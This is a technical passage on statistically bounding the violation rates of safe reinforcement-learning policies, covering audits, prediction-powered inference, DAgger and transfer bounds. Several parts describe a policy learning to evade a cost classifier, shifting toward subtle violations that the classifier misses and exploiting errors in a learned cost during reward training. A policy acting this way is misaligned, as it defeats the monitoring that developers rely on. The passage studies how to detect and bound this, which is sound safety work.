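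If unsafe regions have a minimum width, the guarantee holds again in one dimension, where labels 0.04 apart are close enough. In more dimensions, this approach quickly requires too many labels. A grid with 20 points along each axis has 8,000 points in three dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten.

Developers often train a few networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues do this for the dynamics and report reliable estimates. But a few trained networks are a tiny sample of the networks that fit the data, and networks trained the same way may make the same mistake. Their agreement is useful evidence, but the proof for version spaces does not apply to it.

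### What caution costs in reward

If the class is simple, a cautious policy loses little performance. In the speed example, the policy at 0.58 is about 3% below the highest safe speed. This loss shrinks quickly if the labeller can judge any speed on request. Each label at the middle of the undecided range halves that range, so seven more labels reduce it from 0.12 to less than 0.001.

This approach loses more reward when there are few safe examples. In the driving experiments, Lindner and colleagues' optimiser sometimes found no policy inside a small hull, and the car then waited at the junction and received no reward. Rewards were high with about 200 demonstrations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a simulated walking robot with 150 expert runs. As they raised the confidence level from 30% to 90%, both violations and reward fell.

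An agent may never reach some safe policies, however long it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares the agent's final policy only with those it can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. This comparison excludes any better policy that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

A developer who can tolerate some violations does not have to forbid disputed actions completely. If the true rule is in the class, violations can occur only where the fitting functions disagree or all predict danger, so the violation rate is at most the share of steps the policy spends there. The developer can measure this share without new labels. In the speed example, a policy that spends 99% of its steps at 0.58 and 1% at 0.69 has a violation rate of at most 1%, whichever fitting limit is the true one.

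## Labelling the new policy's own states

A version space guarantees safety only if the assumed class of rules contains the true one, and a transfer inequality needs a limit on how much the policy has changed. Developers who can run the new policy can avoid both requirements by labelling a random sample of the states it visits. This estimates the violation rate directly, so the cost classifier's errors cannot invalidate the result.

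### Audits and transferred bounds

If developers label 3,000 states sampled from the new policy's visits and find no violation, the 3/n rule bounds its violation rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. With labels from the reference policy and a maximum density ratio of 10, bounding the new policy's missed violations at 0.1% requires a missed-violation rate of at most 0.01% on the reference policy's visits, which takes about 30,000 labels without a miss. The developers must then add the rate at which the classifier flags the new policy's states to bound its total violation rate.

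An audit covers only the policy that produced the visits, while the 30,000 reference labels cover every policy with a ratio of at most 10. If K audits must all hold with 95% joint confidence, each needs about 1,000 × ln(20K) clean labels. Auditing six policies takes about 29,000 labels in total and auditing seven takes about 35,000, so the reference approach needs fewer labels when there are seven or more policies.

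The labels in an audit should be independent. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw one visit from each run by stopping the run at random, as in the picture of the occupancy measure.

### When running the policy is the danger

With γ = 0.99, those 3,000 runs last 100 steps on average. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% would commit about 300 violations in those runs, and about three of them would be in the labelled sample. These violations do no harm if the policy writes text that only the labellers read, but they make the audit unacceptable if the policy drives a car on public roads.

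Running the policy in a simulator is safe, but it measures the simulated violation rate rather than the real one. Suppose the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by an average total variation of e per step. The two occupancy measures can then differ by γe/(1 − γ), by the same side-by-side comparison as for changes in actions. With γ = 0.99, e must be below about 0.001% to keep this difference below 0.1 percentage points. Few simulators of the physical world are that accurate, so a simulated audit is better for ruling out bad policies than for certifying good ones.

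Developers can also run the policy under supervision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) considers a rule that takes over when the agent proposes a suspicious action, and proves that over any number of steps

P(violation without the rule) ≤ P(violation with the rule) + P(the policy triggers the rule)

Supervised and unsupervised runs are identical until the rule first intervenes, so supervised runs are enough to estimate both terms. If 3,000 supervised episodes contain neither a violation nor an intervention, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of unsupervised episodes would contain a violation. Six interventions raise the limit to about 0.4%. A rule that often fails to intervene makes the trial more dangerous, but the limit remains valid as long as someone labels the violations the rule misses.

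Staged deployment approaches the new policy through a series of intermediate ones. Suppose the final policy's maximum density ratio to the reference policy is 1,000, and the developers want to show, before running it, that its missed-violation rate is at most 0.2%. With reference labels alone, they would have to show a rate of at most 0.0002% under the reference policy, which takes 1.5 million clean labels. If they instead reach the same policy in ten steps, each with a ratio of at most 2 to the policy before, they have to show a rate of at most 0.1% under the current policy before each step. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each takes about 5,300 clean labels, or 53,000 in total.

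For tasks with one action, the clipped policies of Conformal Policy Control provide such steps, because doubling the clipping bound at most doubles the probability of any action. The proof in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also proceeds in small steps, certifying policies that are close enough to one already certified.

### Prediction-powered inference

True labels are expensive, but the classifier's verdicts on unlabelled visits cost almost nothing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Applied to a violation rate, their estimate is

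(1/N) Σ ĉ over N unlabelled visits + (1/n) Σ (c − ĉ) over n labelled visits

This is the violation-rate identity computed from samples. The unlabelled visits give the flagged rate, and the labelled visits give the missed-violation rate minus the false-alarm rate. The estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is. Its approximate 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 √(variance of (c − ĉ)/n + variance of ĉ/N)

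Suppose the classifier flags 4.8% of 100,000 unlabelled visits. Among 1,000 labelled visits, it misses four violations and raises two false alarms. The estimated violation rate is 4.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 5.0%, ±0.5 percentage points. The 1,000 labels alone would give an interval of about ±1.35 points, and narrowing it to ±0.5 would take about 7,400 labels.

Both samples must come from the new policy, and the classifier must not have been trained on the labels used for the correction. In the speed example, the new policy's flagged rate is zero and the reference policy's labels would add a correction of 5%, so the estimate would be 5% for a policy that violates the constraint at every step. Simulated runs need another method because, as *PERRY* (2025) points out, both the visits and their labels are synthetic.

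A poor classifier can make the interval wider than using the labels alone. Suppose 2% of visits are unsafe, and the classifier misses violations on 0.8% of visits and raises false alarms on 1.8%. With 1,000 labels, the prediction-powered interval is about ±1.0 points, compared with ±0.87 from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ:

rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled visits − flagged rate on labelled visits)

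Setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier, and λ = 1 gives the original estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased. In this example, the best λ is about 0.39 and the interval is ±0.76 points.

These savings largely disappear when developers certify a very safe policy. If training has driven the flagged rate to zero, every ĉ is zero and the formula gives the violation rate in the labelled sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative predictions do not reduce the number of labels needed. The interval can also be far too narrow. If 1,000 labels show no classifier errors, the estimated variance of c − ĉ is zero, although the missed-violation rate could still be 0.3%. For rare violations, developers should use the exact binomial limit.

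### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Another correction reuses old labels. The classifier's sensitivity is 1 minus its miss rate, and its specificity is the share of safe visits that it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)

Solving for the violation rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

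violation rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimator when one language model grades another's responses. The estimator tolerates a change in the share of unsafe visits, which is its advantage. In the paper's simulation, the share of correct responses was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The estimator remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference did not, because its correction came from labelled data with a different share of correct responses.

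This holds only if the classifier's error rates within the safe and unsafe classes stay the same, but training changes the miss rate, as in the speed example. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of blunt violations and 20% of subtle ones, and never raises a false alarm. If 90% of the reference policy's violations are blunt, the classifier's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, is 87.5%. Training teaches the new policy to avoid being flagged, so 90% of its violations are subtle and the sensitivity falls to 27.5%. If 4% of the new policy's visits are unsafe, the classifier flags 1.1% of all its visits. Dividing by the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 1.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

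Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how shared error rates can distort a comparison of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers: its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the estimator's denominator, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A small denominator magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and correcting both models with shared rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap.

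*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests whether an old calibration still holds before applying it. No correction helps when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that caught about a fifth of known failure patterns in customer-service agents, and concludes that a judge's rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

### Dataset aggregation

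Developers who find violations in an audit usually want to fix the policy as well as measure it. They can repeat a loop:

1. Run the current policy and label a sample of its visits.
2. Add the labels to those from all earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the cost classifier on the combined data.
4. Optimise a new policy against the new classifier.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced dataset aggregation, or DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In imitation learning, a classifier learns to choose the action that an expert would choose. If it errs on a share ε of the expert's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to states the expert never visits. With T = 200 and ε = 0.1%, that is up to 40 mistakes. If the classifier's error is also 0.1% on the states it visits itself, it makes 0.2 mistakes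 on average. DAgger aims for this lower figure by collecting labels on those states.

The proof treats each round as one move in a game. The learner commits to a classifier ĉᵢ, the policy trained against it determines which states appear, and only then do the labels arrive. Let Lᵢ(ĉ) be the loss of classifier ĉ on the visits of round i. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that

average of Lᵢ(ĉᵢ) over N rounds ≤ lowest average loss of any single classifier on the same rounds + regret

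where the regret shrinks to zero as N grows. Retraining on all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The regret then falls roughly as 1/N. If the loss is also an upper bound on the error rate, the average error of the classifiers, each on its own policy's visits, is nearly as low as the loss of the best single classifier.

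At least one round must do as well as the average. A policy picked at random from the sequence matches the average in expectation, so developers can use the guarantee without finding the best round.

Ross and Bagnell extend the argument to a learned model of the environment that a planner optimises against. This is closer to how a cost classifier is used. If they train the model once, their bound contains the density ratio between the final policy and the training data, which can be arbitrarily large. Their loop takes half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, which removes the final policy's density ratio from the bound.

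### Why the loop does not certify the last policy

The average covers policies that have already run, but step 4 produces a policy that may visit unlabelled states. In the speed example, suppose the classifier puts its limit halfway between 0.58, the highest speed labelled safe, and 0.70, the lowest labelled unsafe. Each policy drives at the limit, and the developers label that speed.

| Round | Classifier's limit | Violation rate |
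|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.6025 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.59875 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.600625 | 100% |

The limit approaches the true value of 0.60, but every even-numbered round violates the constraint at every step. This is consistent with the theorem. The labels accumulate on both sides of 0.60, and a classifier whose score changes smoothly with speed cannot separate them confidently. Even the best single classifier therefore has a high loss, so the guaranteed average is high too.

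*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the policies can get steadily worse. In its example, a policy is a single number x, which moves the system to θx at a cost of (θx − x)². The best choice is x = 0. In each round, the algorithm picks the x that best fits the states visited so far. With θ = 10 and a starting value of 1, x goes from 1 to 10, 55 and then 220, and the cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million.

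In general, θ measures how strongly a change of policy shifts the training problem, relative to how sharply the loss curves. Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy converges if θ is below 1 and can diverge if θ is above 1. A strong enough penalty that keeps the policy close to the expert restores convergence, but multiplies the remaining error by a constant. Letting the expert choose some of the actions during data collection also restores convergence in theory, but with θ = 2 and 100 steps, the expert would have to choose more than 99.3% of the actions.

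The last policy therefore needs its own audit or a transferred bound based on labels kept out of training. If the developers audit several rounds and deploy the first policy that passes, the union bound applies here too.

### The safety paradox

As the loop produces safer policies, it also finds fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this scarcity undermines the safety it came from. They study functions that predict long-run safety, such as

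F(x) = average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps before the policy, starting from state x, first violates the constraint. F is zero only if the policy never does. An algorithm can estimate F(x) by averaging γᴺ over K runs.

Their first theorem assumes that N has a finite mean μ and a finite variance σ². The expected relative error of the estimate is then at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

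The other theorem gives conditions under which a policy that is safer in all the states considered has at least as large a variance σ² in each of them. A policy counts as safer if it is less likely to reduce the distance to violation. The theorem assumes that this distance can change only by a limited amount per step and that, far from danger, the time taken to cover the first stretch is only weakly correlated with the time taken for the rest.

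A random walk illustrates the result. An agent starts 10 steps from danger, and each step takes it closer with probability p and further away otherwise. The variance of N is 10 × 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. (The paper prints 10² in place of 10, which does not affect the conclusion.) With γ = 0.99 and 100 runs, reducing p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the error bound from about 0.35% to 23%, while the actual average error rises from about 0.2% to 2%. The bound exaggerates a real effect in this example, partly because its last term does not shrink with more runs.

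The theorem also covers only states from which a violation is certain to happen eventually, and it requires the agent to approach danger at least half the time. This leaves out the policies that matter most, because a good policy usually moves away from danger.

### A policy that seeks violations

Yang and colleagues address this by training a dual policy to violate the constraint while staying close to the main policy. When the main policy classifies more than 95% of recent states as safe in the long run, the dual policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same.

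The dual policy visits different states, so the algorithm weights its data by the trajectory likelihood ratio up to the current step. This ratio is a product of per-step ratios and can shrink almost to zero. A limit on the KL divergence between the two policies is meant to prevent this, but the algorithm used a limit of 5 per step, so the average log ratio could fall to −50 over ten steps. Test results were similar at limits of 2 and 5, but a limit of 10 raised the average cost 20-fold.

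The researchers tested the method in 14 simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives results for four of these tasks from the last tenth of training. Cost is the number of violating steps per episode.

| Task | Cost without dual policy | Cost with dual policy | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point Push | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
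| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

Averaged over all 14 tasks, the method had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms, and its reward was nearly tied for the highest. The improvement was clearest in Point Goal, but results varied a lot between runs in Point Push and Hopper. Without the dual policy, fewer than 1% of stored samples were violations in nearly all tasks. With it, the share was about ten times higher in most tasks, and the long-run safety function had a smaller error in the four tasks where the researchers measured it. They intend the method only for simulators, where violations do no damage.

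The theorems do not apply to a per-state cost classifier. Long-run safety depends on what the policy does next, so its value changes with every policy update. The true cost of a state and action stays the same, so old labels remain correct, and the classifier's error does not depend on the time until the next violation.

Unsafe examples are still scarce when the labels come from the new policy's own states. Among 10,000 labelled visits, about 100 are unsafe if the policy's violation rate is 1%, and about one is unsafe if the rate is 0.01%. A classifier retrained only on the newest policy's visits could become inaccurate near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so it makes sense to keep the labels from every round. The scarcity does not make certification harder, because the 3/n rule needs no unsafe examples.

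Developers can also reward a separate policy for reaching unsafe states that the classifier marks as safe. Labels for the states it visits are useful for training the classifier, but they cannot simply be added to an audit of the new policy, because they come from a different policy's visits.

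## Why the computed bound exceeds the observed violation rate

The computed bound is usually much higher than the violation rate observed in an audit, but the true rate may be closer to the bound. If 50 labelled visits contain no violation, the true rate could still be 5.8%, so the audit does not show that a bound of 5% is loose. If a larger audit confirms the gap, developers can find out why by repeating the calculation one step at a time and noting how much each step adds to the bound.

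### What each step adds

In the three-region example, suppose the classifier misses violations on 0.5% of visits in every region. The new policy's missed-violation rate is then also 0.5%, no matter how it moves visits between regions. A developer who doesn't know that the errors are spread evenly would compute a higher bound on that rate.

| What the developer knows | Limit on ε′ | What would remove the increase |
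|---|---|---|
| The miss rate in every region | 0.5% | – |
| Only the overall rate, 0.5%, and the maximum ratio, 10 | 5% | Labels that show where the errors are |
| Five misses in 1,000 labels, and the maximum ratio | 10.5% | More labels from the reference policy |
| The same labels, and an average action distance of 1% | 101% | A measurement of where the new policy's visits go |

The last row uses the horizon factor with γ = 0.99. A smaller action distance would hardly lower the limit, because the new policy has moved 40% of its visits. Moving that many takes an average action distance of at least 0.4%, which still gives a limit of 41%.

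More reference labels reduce only the sampling error. With 50 misses in 10,000 labels, the ratio bound falls from 10.5% to 6.3%, and with 500 misses in 100,000 it falls to 5.4%. It cannot fall below 5%, because the total count of misses doesn't show where they are. False alarms also loosen the bound on all violations, and developers can measure this effect by labelling a sample of the flagged visits.

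Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, made a similar breakdown for image classifiers. They surveyed 25 earlier bounds on a classifier's error under a new distribution. None of the original papers had computed the whole bound, and only three of the bounds could be estimated without labels from the new distribution. They then built two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays, each with a maximum density ratio of about 11. All four bounds they calculated were initially above 100%.

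Much of the excess came from sampling terms, especially where the density ratio multiplied them. These bounds reuse the training data, so they include a penalty for how far training moved the network's weights, measured as a KL divergence. Under one common choice of settings with 50,000 labels, a divergence of 1,000 adds 4 percentage points to the bound if the distribution stays the same, but 44 points if the maximum density ratio is 11. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced the penalty by measuring the movement from weights trained on part of the data, and some bounds then became informative. Developers can avoid this penalty by testing the cost classifier on held-out labels.

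The researchers also found that weighting each error by its own density ratio generally gave a tighter bound than multiplying all errors by the maximum ratio, although they assumed that they knew the ratios exactly.

### Locating the errors

If labellers check ten of the reference policy's visits to the rare region and find no misses, the miss rate there could still be 26%, because a rate that high would produce no misses in ten checks about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The new policy spends 10% of its visits in the rare region, so this adds 2.6 percentage points to the bound. With 300 checks and no misses, the miss rate is at most 1% at the same confidence level, which adds only 0.1 points.

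Adding up the regions gives

ε′ ≤ Σ (new policy's share of visits in the region) × (upper limit on the miss rate in the region)

All the limits must hold together. With three regions, each needs 98.3% confidence for a combined 95%, and the 3/n rule becomes 4.1/n.

The sum depends heavily on how the labels are divided among common, uncommon and rare visits. A random sample of 1,000 reference visits contains about 900 common, 90 uncommon and 10 rare ones. If all are clean, the sum is 5.4%, which is worse than the 3% that the ratio bound gives for the same labels. If the developers instead label 500 common, 400 uncommon and 100 rare visits, the sum is 1.2%. They need a log of about 10,000 reference visits to find 100 rare ones, but they still label only 1,000.

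This calculation assumes that the two policies distribute their visits the same way within each region. If the new policy favours some part of a region by a factor of up to r, developers must multiply that region's miss rate by r. In the speed example, the new policy stays at a single speed, so r is infinite however narrow the regions are. Developers must also choose the regions before they see the labels, since otherwise they could draw the boundaries around the misses.

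### Smooth constraints and classifiers

Dividing the states into regions does not help where the new policy has no overlap with the reference policy. A smoothness assumption can. Suppose labellers can measure a safety margin g(x), which is negative when the state x is unsafe, and the classifier produces an estimate ĝ(x) and passes x when the estimate is zero or more. If g has Lipschitz constant L and ĝ has Lipschitz constant L̂, then for any labelled point xᵢ

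|ĝ(x) − g(x)| ≤ |ĝ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (L + L̂) · distance(x, xᵢ)

because each function can change only by its own constant times the distance. A state is safe if ĝ(x) is at least as large as the right-hand side.

In the speed example, g is 0.60 minus the speed and ĝ is 0.65 minus the speed, so both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the error is 0.05 everywhere. With a reading every 0.04, every speed is within 0.02 of a reading, so the error is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. A policy that keeps ĝ at 0.09 or higher never exceeds a speed of 0.56, which is below the limit of 0.60, so it is safe. This holds even if the policy stays at one speed, which makes the density ratio infinite.

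The readings have to cover every region the policy might enter, which is impractical with many state variables. Developers can calculate an upper limit on L̂, often a very large one, from the network's weights, but they cannot do this for the real constraint.

The method fails if the assumed L is too small. For example, the earlier machine might also vibrate dangerously between 0.30 and 0.32, with the nearest readings at 0.29 and 0.33. The margins at those readings, 0.31 and 0.27, fit L = 1 exactly, so the calculation certifies the dangerous strip as safe. But the margin falls from 0.31 to zero within a distance of 0.01, 31 times faster than assumed. The steepest slope between readings is only a lower bound on L. Like Gaussian-process bands, this method cannot use yes-or-no labels.

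### A margin around the boundary

Another assumption is that few visits fall close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a fairly accurate classifier makes most of its mistakes. At a missed violation, g is negative but ĝ is not. If the estimate is off by less than t, then ĝ must lie between 0 and t. Therefore

ε′ ≤ (share of new visits with 0 ≤ ĝ < t) + (share of new visits where ĝ is off by t or more)

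Developers can count the first share without labels. The second still requires labels from the new policy or an assumption such as smoothness.

Theorists often assume a margin condition, under which the share of visits within t of the boundary is at most a constant times t. In the speed example, the reference policy satisfies this condition, but the new policy does not, because all its visits are at ĝ = 0. Checking the condition on the reference data therefore doesn't guarantee that it holds after training.

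Developers can instead enforce a margin by training the policy to keep ĝ above t. If the policy obeys this stricter rule, the first share is zero, but the policy may not obey it. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar buffer on the total cost of an episode. They used an existing sequence model that chooses actions to match a target cost, and set the target at 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the real limit. In a task where a car drives in circles, lowering the target from 100% to 70% reduced the cost from 0.90 to 0.61 times the limit. In one road-driving task, the same change reduced the cost only from 1.92 to 1.85 times the limit.

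### Discrepancy over a function class

Total variation considers every possible set of states. An alternative is to choose a class H of classifiers and consider only the sets on which two members of H disagree. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, credit this measure to Ben-David and co-authors (2010). Let d be the largest difference between the two policies in how often any two members of H disagree. For any classifier in H,

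error under the new policy ≤ error under the reference policy + d + λ

where λ, the joint error, is the lowest total that any single member of H achieves when its error rates under both policies are added together. These error rates include false alarms, so the right-hand side also limits ε′.

*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows where λ comes from. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

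1. Under the new policy, the classifier's error is at most its disagreement with h* plus the error of h*.
2. Switching to the reference policy changes that disagreement by at most d.
3. Under the reference policy, the disagreement is at most the classifier's error plus the error of h*.

The two errors of h* add up to λ. If the true rule is in H, then λ is zero.

The gain over total variation can be large. Suppose the reference policy visits all speeds uniformly, as before, and a new policy visits only 100 evenly spaced speeds, each equally often. The total variation is 100% and the density ratio is infinite. But if H contains only single upper limits, any two members disagree only on the interval between their limits, and the fractions of visits that the two policies make to any interval differ by at most 1 percentage point. The classifier with its limit at 0.65 has an error of 5% under the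 reference policy, so if the true rule is also a single upper limit, the classifier's error under the new policy is at most 6%.

Now suppose the machine also vibrates dangerously at exactly those 100 speeds. The reference policy almost never hits one of them, so its labels look the same as before, and d is still 1%. The new policy violates the constraint at every step, and the classifier misses 65% of its visits. The joint error λ rises from 0 to 60% because no upper limit fits both policies' labels. The bound is now 66%, which is correct, but a developer who assumed λ was zero would still report 6%.

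The developers cannot detect this change from the old labels or the new unlabelled visits. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that its version of the joint-error term cannot be estimated without labels from the new distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* mentions a method that estimates λ consistently once some of those labels are available. But the developers could then use the labels for a direct audit, which needs no assumption about H.

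For neural networks, d is also hard to calculate. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that nobody can search the whole class for the largest difference, and that an incomplete search gives only a lower bound on d, while the inequality requires an upper bound.

### Constants assumed in recent theorems

Some safety theorems look much stronger than these inequalities because they assume a limit on the quantity that is hard to bound. Su and colleagues' Boundary-to-Region method, for example, discards recorded episodes whose cost exceeds the limit κ and trains a sequence model on the rest as if each had started with the full budget κ.

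Their safety theorem concerns episodes of H steps with a cost of at most m per step. It assumes that, during deployment, the agent's implicit cost predictions are wrong by at most σ per step on average, and that the predicted total stays a margin below κ. The theorem then gives

P(total cost ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp(−(δ − σH)²/(2Hm²))

expected total cost ≤ κ − (δ − σH)

where δ, which must exceed σH, sets the size of the margin. The stated assumption puts the predicted total only δ/2 below κ, and with that margin the printed proof limits the cost to κ + δ/2 instead of κ. Requiring a margin of δ closes this gap.

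For a binary prediction, σ bounds the error rate under the deployed policy. The theorem therefore assumes the bound that transfer inequalities are meant to derive. Su and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar states can break this assumption. Measuring σ would require labels from the deployed policy, and those labels would give the violation rate directly. The model also outputs actions rather than costs, so there is no explicit prediction to compare with the labels.

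The probability bound is also weak for rare violations. For 200-step episodes with a limit of 10 violations and the repaired margin, the formula guarantees only a 22% chance of staying within the limit, even if the predicted cost and σ are both zero. The method did far better in simulations, where its average cost was within the limit in 35 of 38 tasks.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, put the difficulty into a different constant. Their method first trains a policy on recorded data to minimise cost, then fine-tunes it for reward with a penalty on cost. The theory assumes a bounded concentrability coefficient C, which is a limit on the maximum density ratio for every policy under consideration. With n recorded steps and a network of p parameters in k layers, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − ϱ

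expected discounted cost ≤ κ + O( m √C · √(p k ln p + ln(1/ϱ)) / ((1 − γ)² √n) )

where O(·) hides an unstated constant. Setting that constant to 1, suppose there are 100,000 parameters, three layers and a million recorded steps, with C = 10, m = 1 and γ = 0.99. The second term is then about 59,000, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100.

Developers can sometimes cap C by design for a language model that gives one response per prompt, but they can rarely even measure it for an agent that acts over many steps. The assumption must also hold for every policy that training might consider. LexiSafe limits the KL divergence between the policies' action choices, and so does the problem formulation in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), but this limit does not give a value for C.

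Knowing C would not be enough either, because one step in the LexiSafe proof treats an average error as a limit on the largest error. Suppose an estimate is wrong by 1 on 0.01% of the recorded visits and exact everywhere else. With C = 10, that step would limit the largest error to √(10 × 0.0001), or about 0.03, although it is 1. The same calculation is a valid limit on the average error under any policy with a ratio of at most 10.

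The safety theorem also applies only to the policy obtained by minimising cost. The theorem for the reward-trained policy bounds its loss of reward, not its cost. The paper therefore has no theorem that limits the cost of the policy the developers would deploy, and reward training is the stage at which exploiting errors in a learned cost can increase a policy's reward.

### Are the errors really in the worst places?

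One reading of the gap between bounds and observed rates is that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic. The real constraint existed before the classifier, and nobody designed it to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this argument into a method. They train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on the old data and disagree with it on the new data as much as possible. If the true rule is no worse than the critic in this respect, then

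new error ≤ old error + critic's disagreement on new data − critic's disagreement on old data

plus an allowance for sampling. The method needs no labels from the new distribution.

Marchant and colleagues tested such bounds on 130 combinations of image classifiers and natural shifts in the data. When the permitted failure probability was small, the bounds failed more often than permitted. They proved that the usual training losses can lead to a critic that is too weak, and they proposed a better loss. With only two classes, the new loss is equivalent to the old ones, so it offers no improvement for a classifier that only separates safe from unsafe. They also altered up to half of the new images to make the true error exceed the bound, and concluded that the method's assumptions may not hold in practice.

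The opposing view is that reinforcement learning is more like this attack than like a natural shift. The policy changes in response to the classifier, even though the constraint does not, as the speed example showed. The Correlated Proxies experiments support this view, since unrestricted optimisation of an imperfect reward left the true reward below the reference policy's in all five environments.

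A critic can catch some of these cases. In the speed example, a critic with an upper limit just below 0.65 matches the classifier on almost all the old visits but differs from it on every new one, so the bound correctly rises above 100%. But the critics in these image experiments were mostly a single new layer on top of the classifier's own features. If those features leave out something that determines safety, such as the machine's load, the critic cannot represent the true rule, and the bound may be far too low.

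Labels already collected provide some evidence about which reading fits a given system. The factor by which training multiplies the missed-violation rate, ε′/ε, equals the average density ratio at the missed violations. In the three-region example, this factor is 1 if the errors fall evenly and 10 if they all lie in the rare region. If four of five misses are in the common region and one is in the rare region, the estimate is 2.4, but the single rare miss accounts for most of it. The estimate also omits any violations in places the reference policy never visited.

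A small sample from the new policy is more decisive, if developers can collect one safely. For example, to test whether the new missed-violation rate is 0.5%, as it would be if errors were spread evenly, or 5%, the worst case, they can label 200 visits and conclude that it is 5% if they find four or more missed violations. The chance of a wrong answer is about 2% if the true rate is 0.5% and about 1% if it is 5%.

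A high missed-violation rate may have a cause other than optimisation against the classifier. To test this, developers can compare the new policy with others that have moved just as far from the reference policy but were trained without the classifier. In the rough comparison that Pandit and colleagues' data allow, the model trained without their classifier had the higher missed-violation rate, so optimisation against the classifier is not the most likely explanation there. Developers can also label samples from successive stages of training. If the missed-violation rate keeps rising while the flagged rate falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the classifier. A flat trend is reassuring only about the training so far, because the policy may later find a high-reward violation that the classifier misses.
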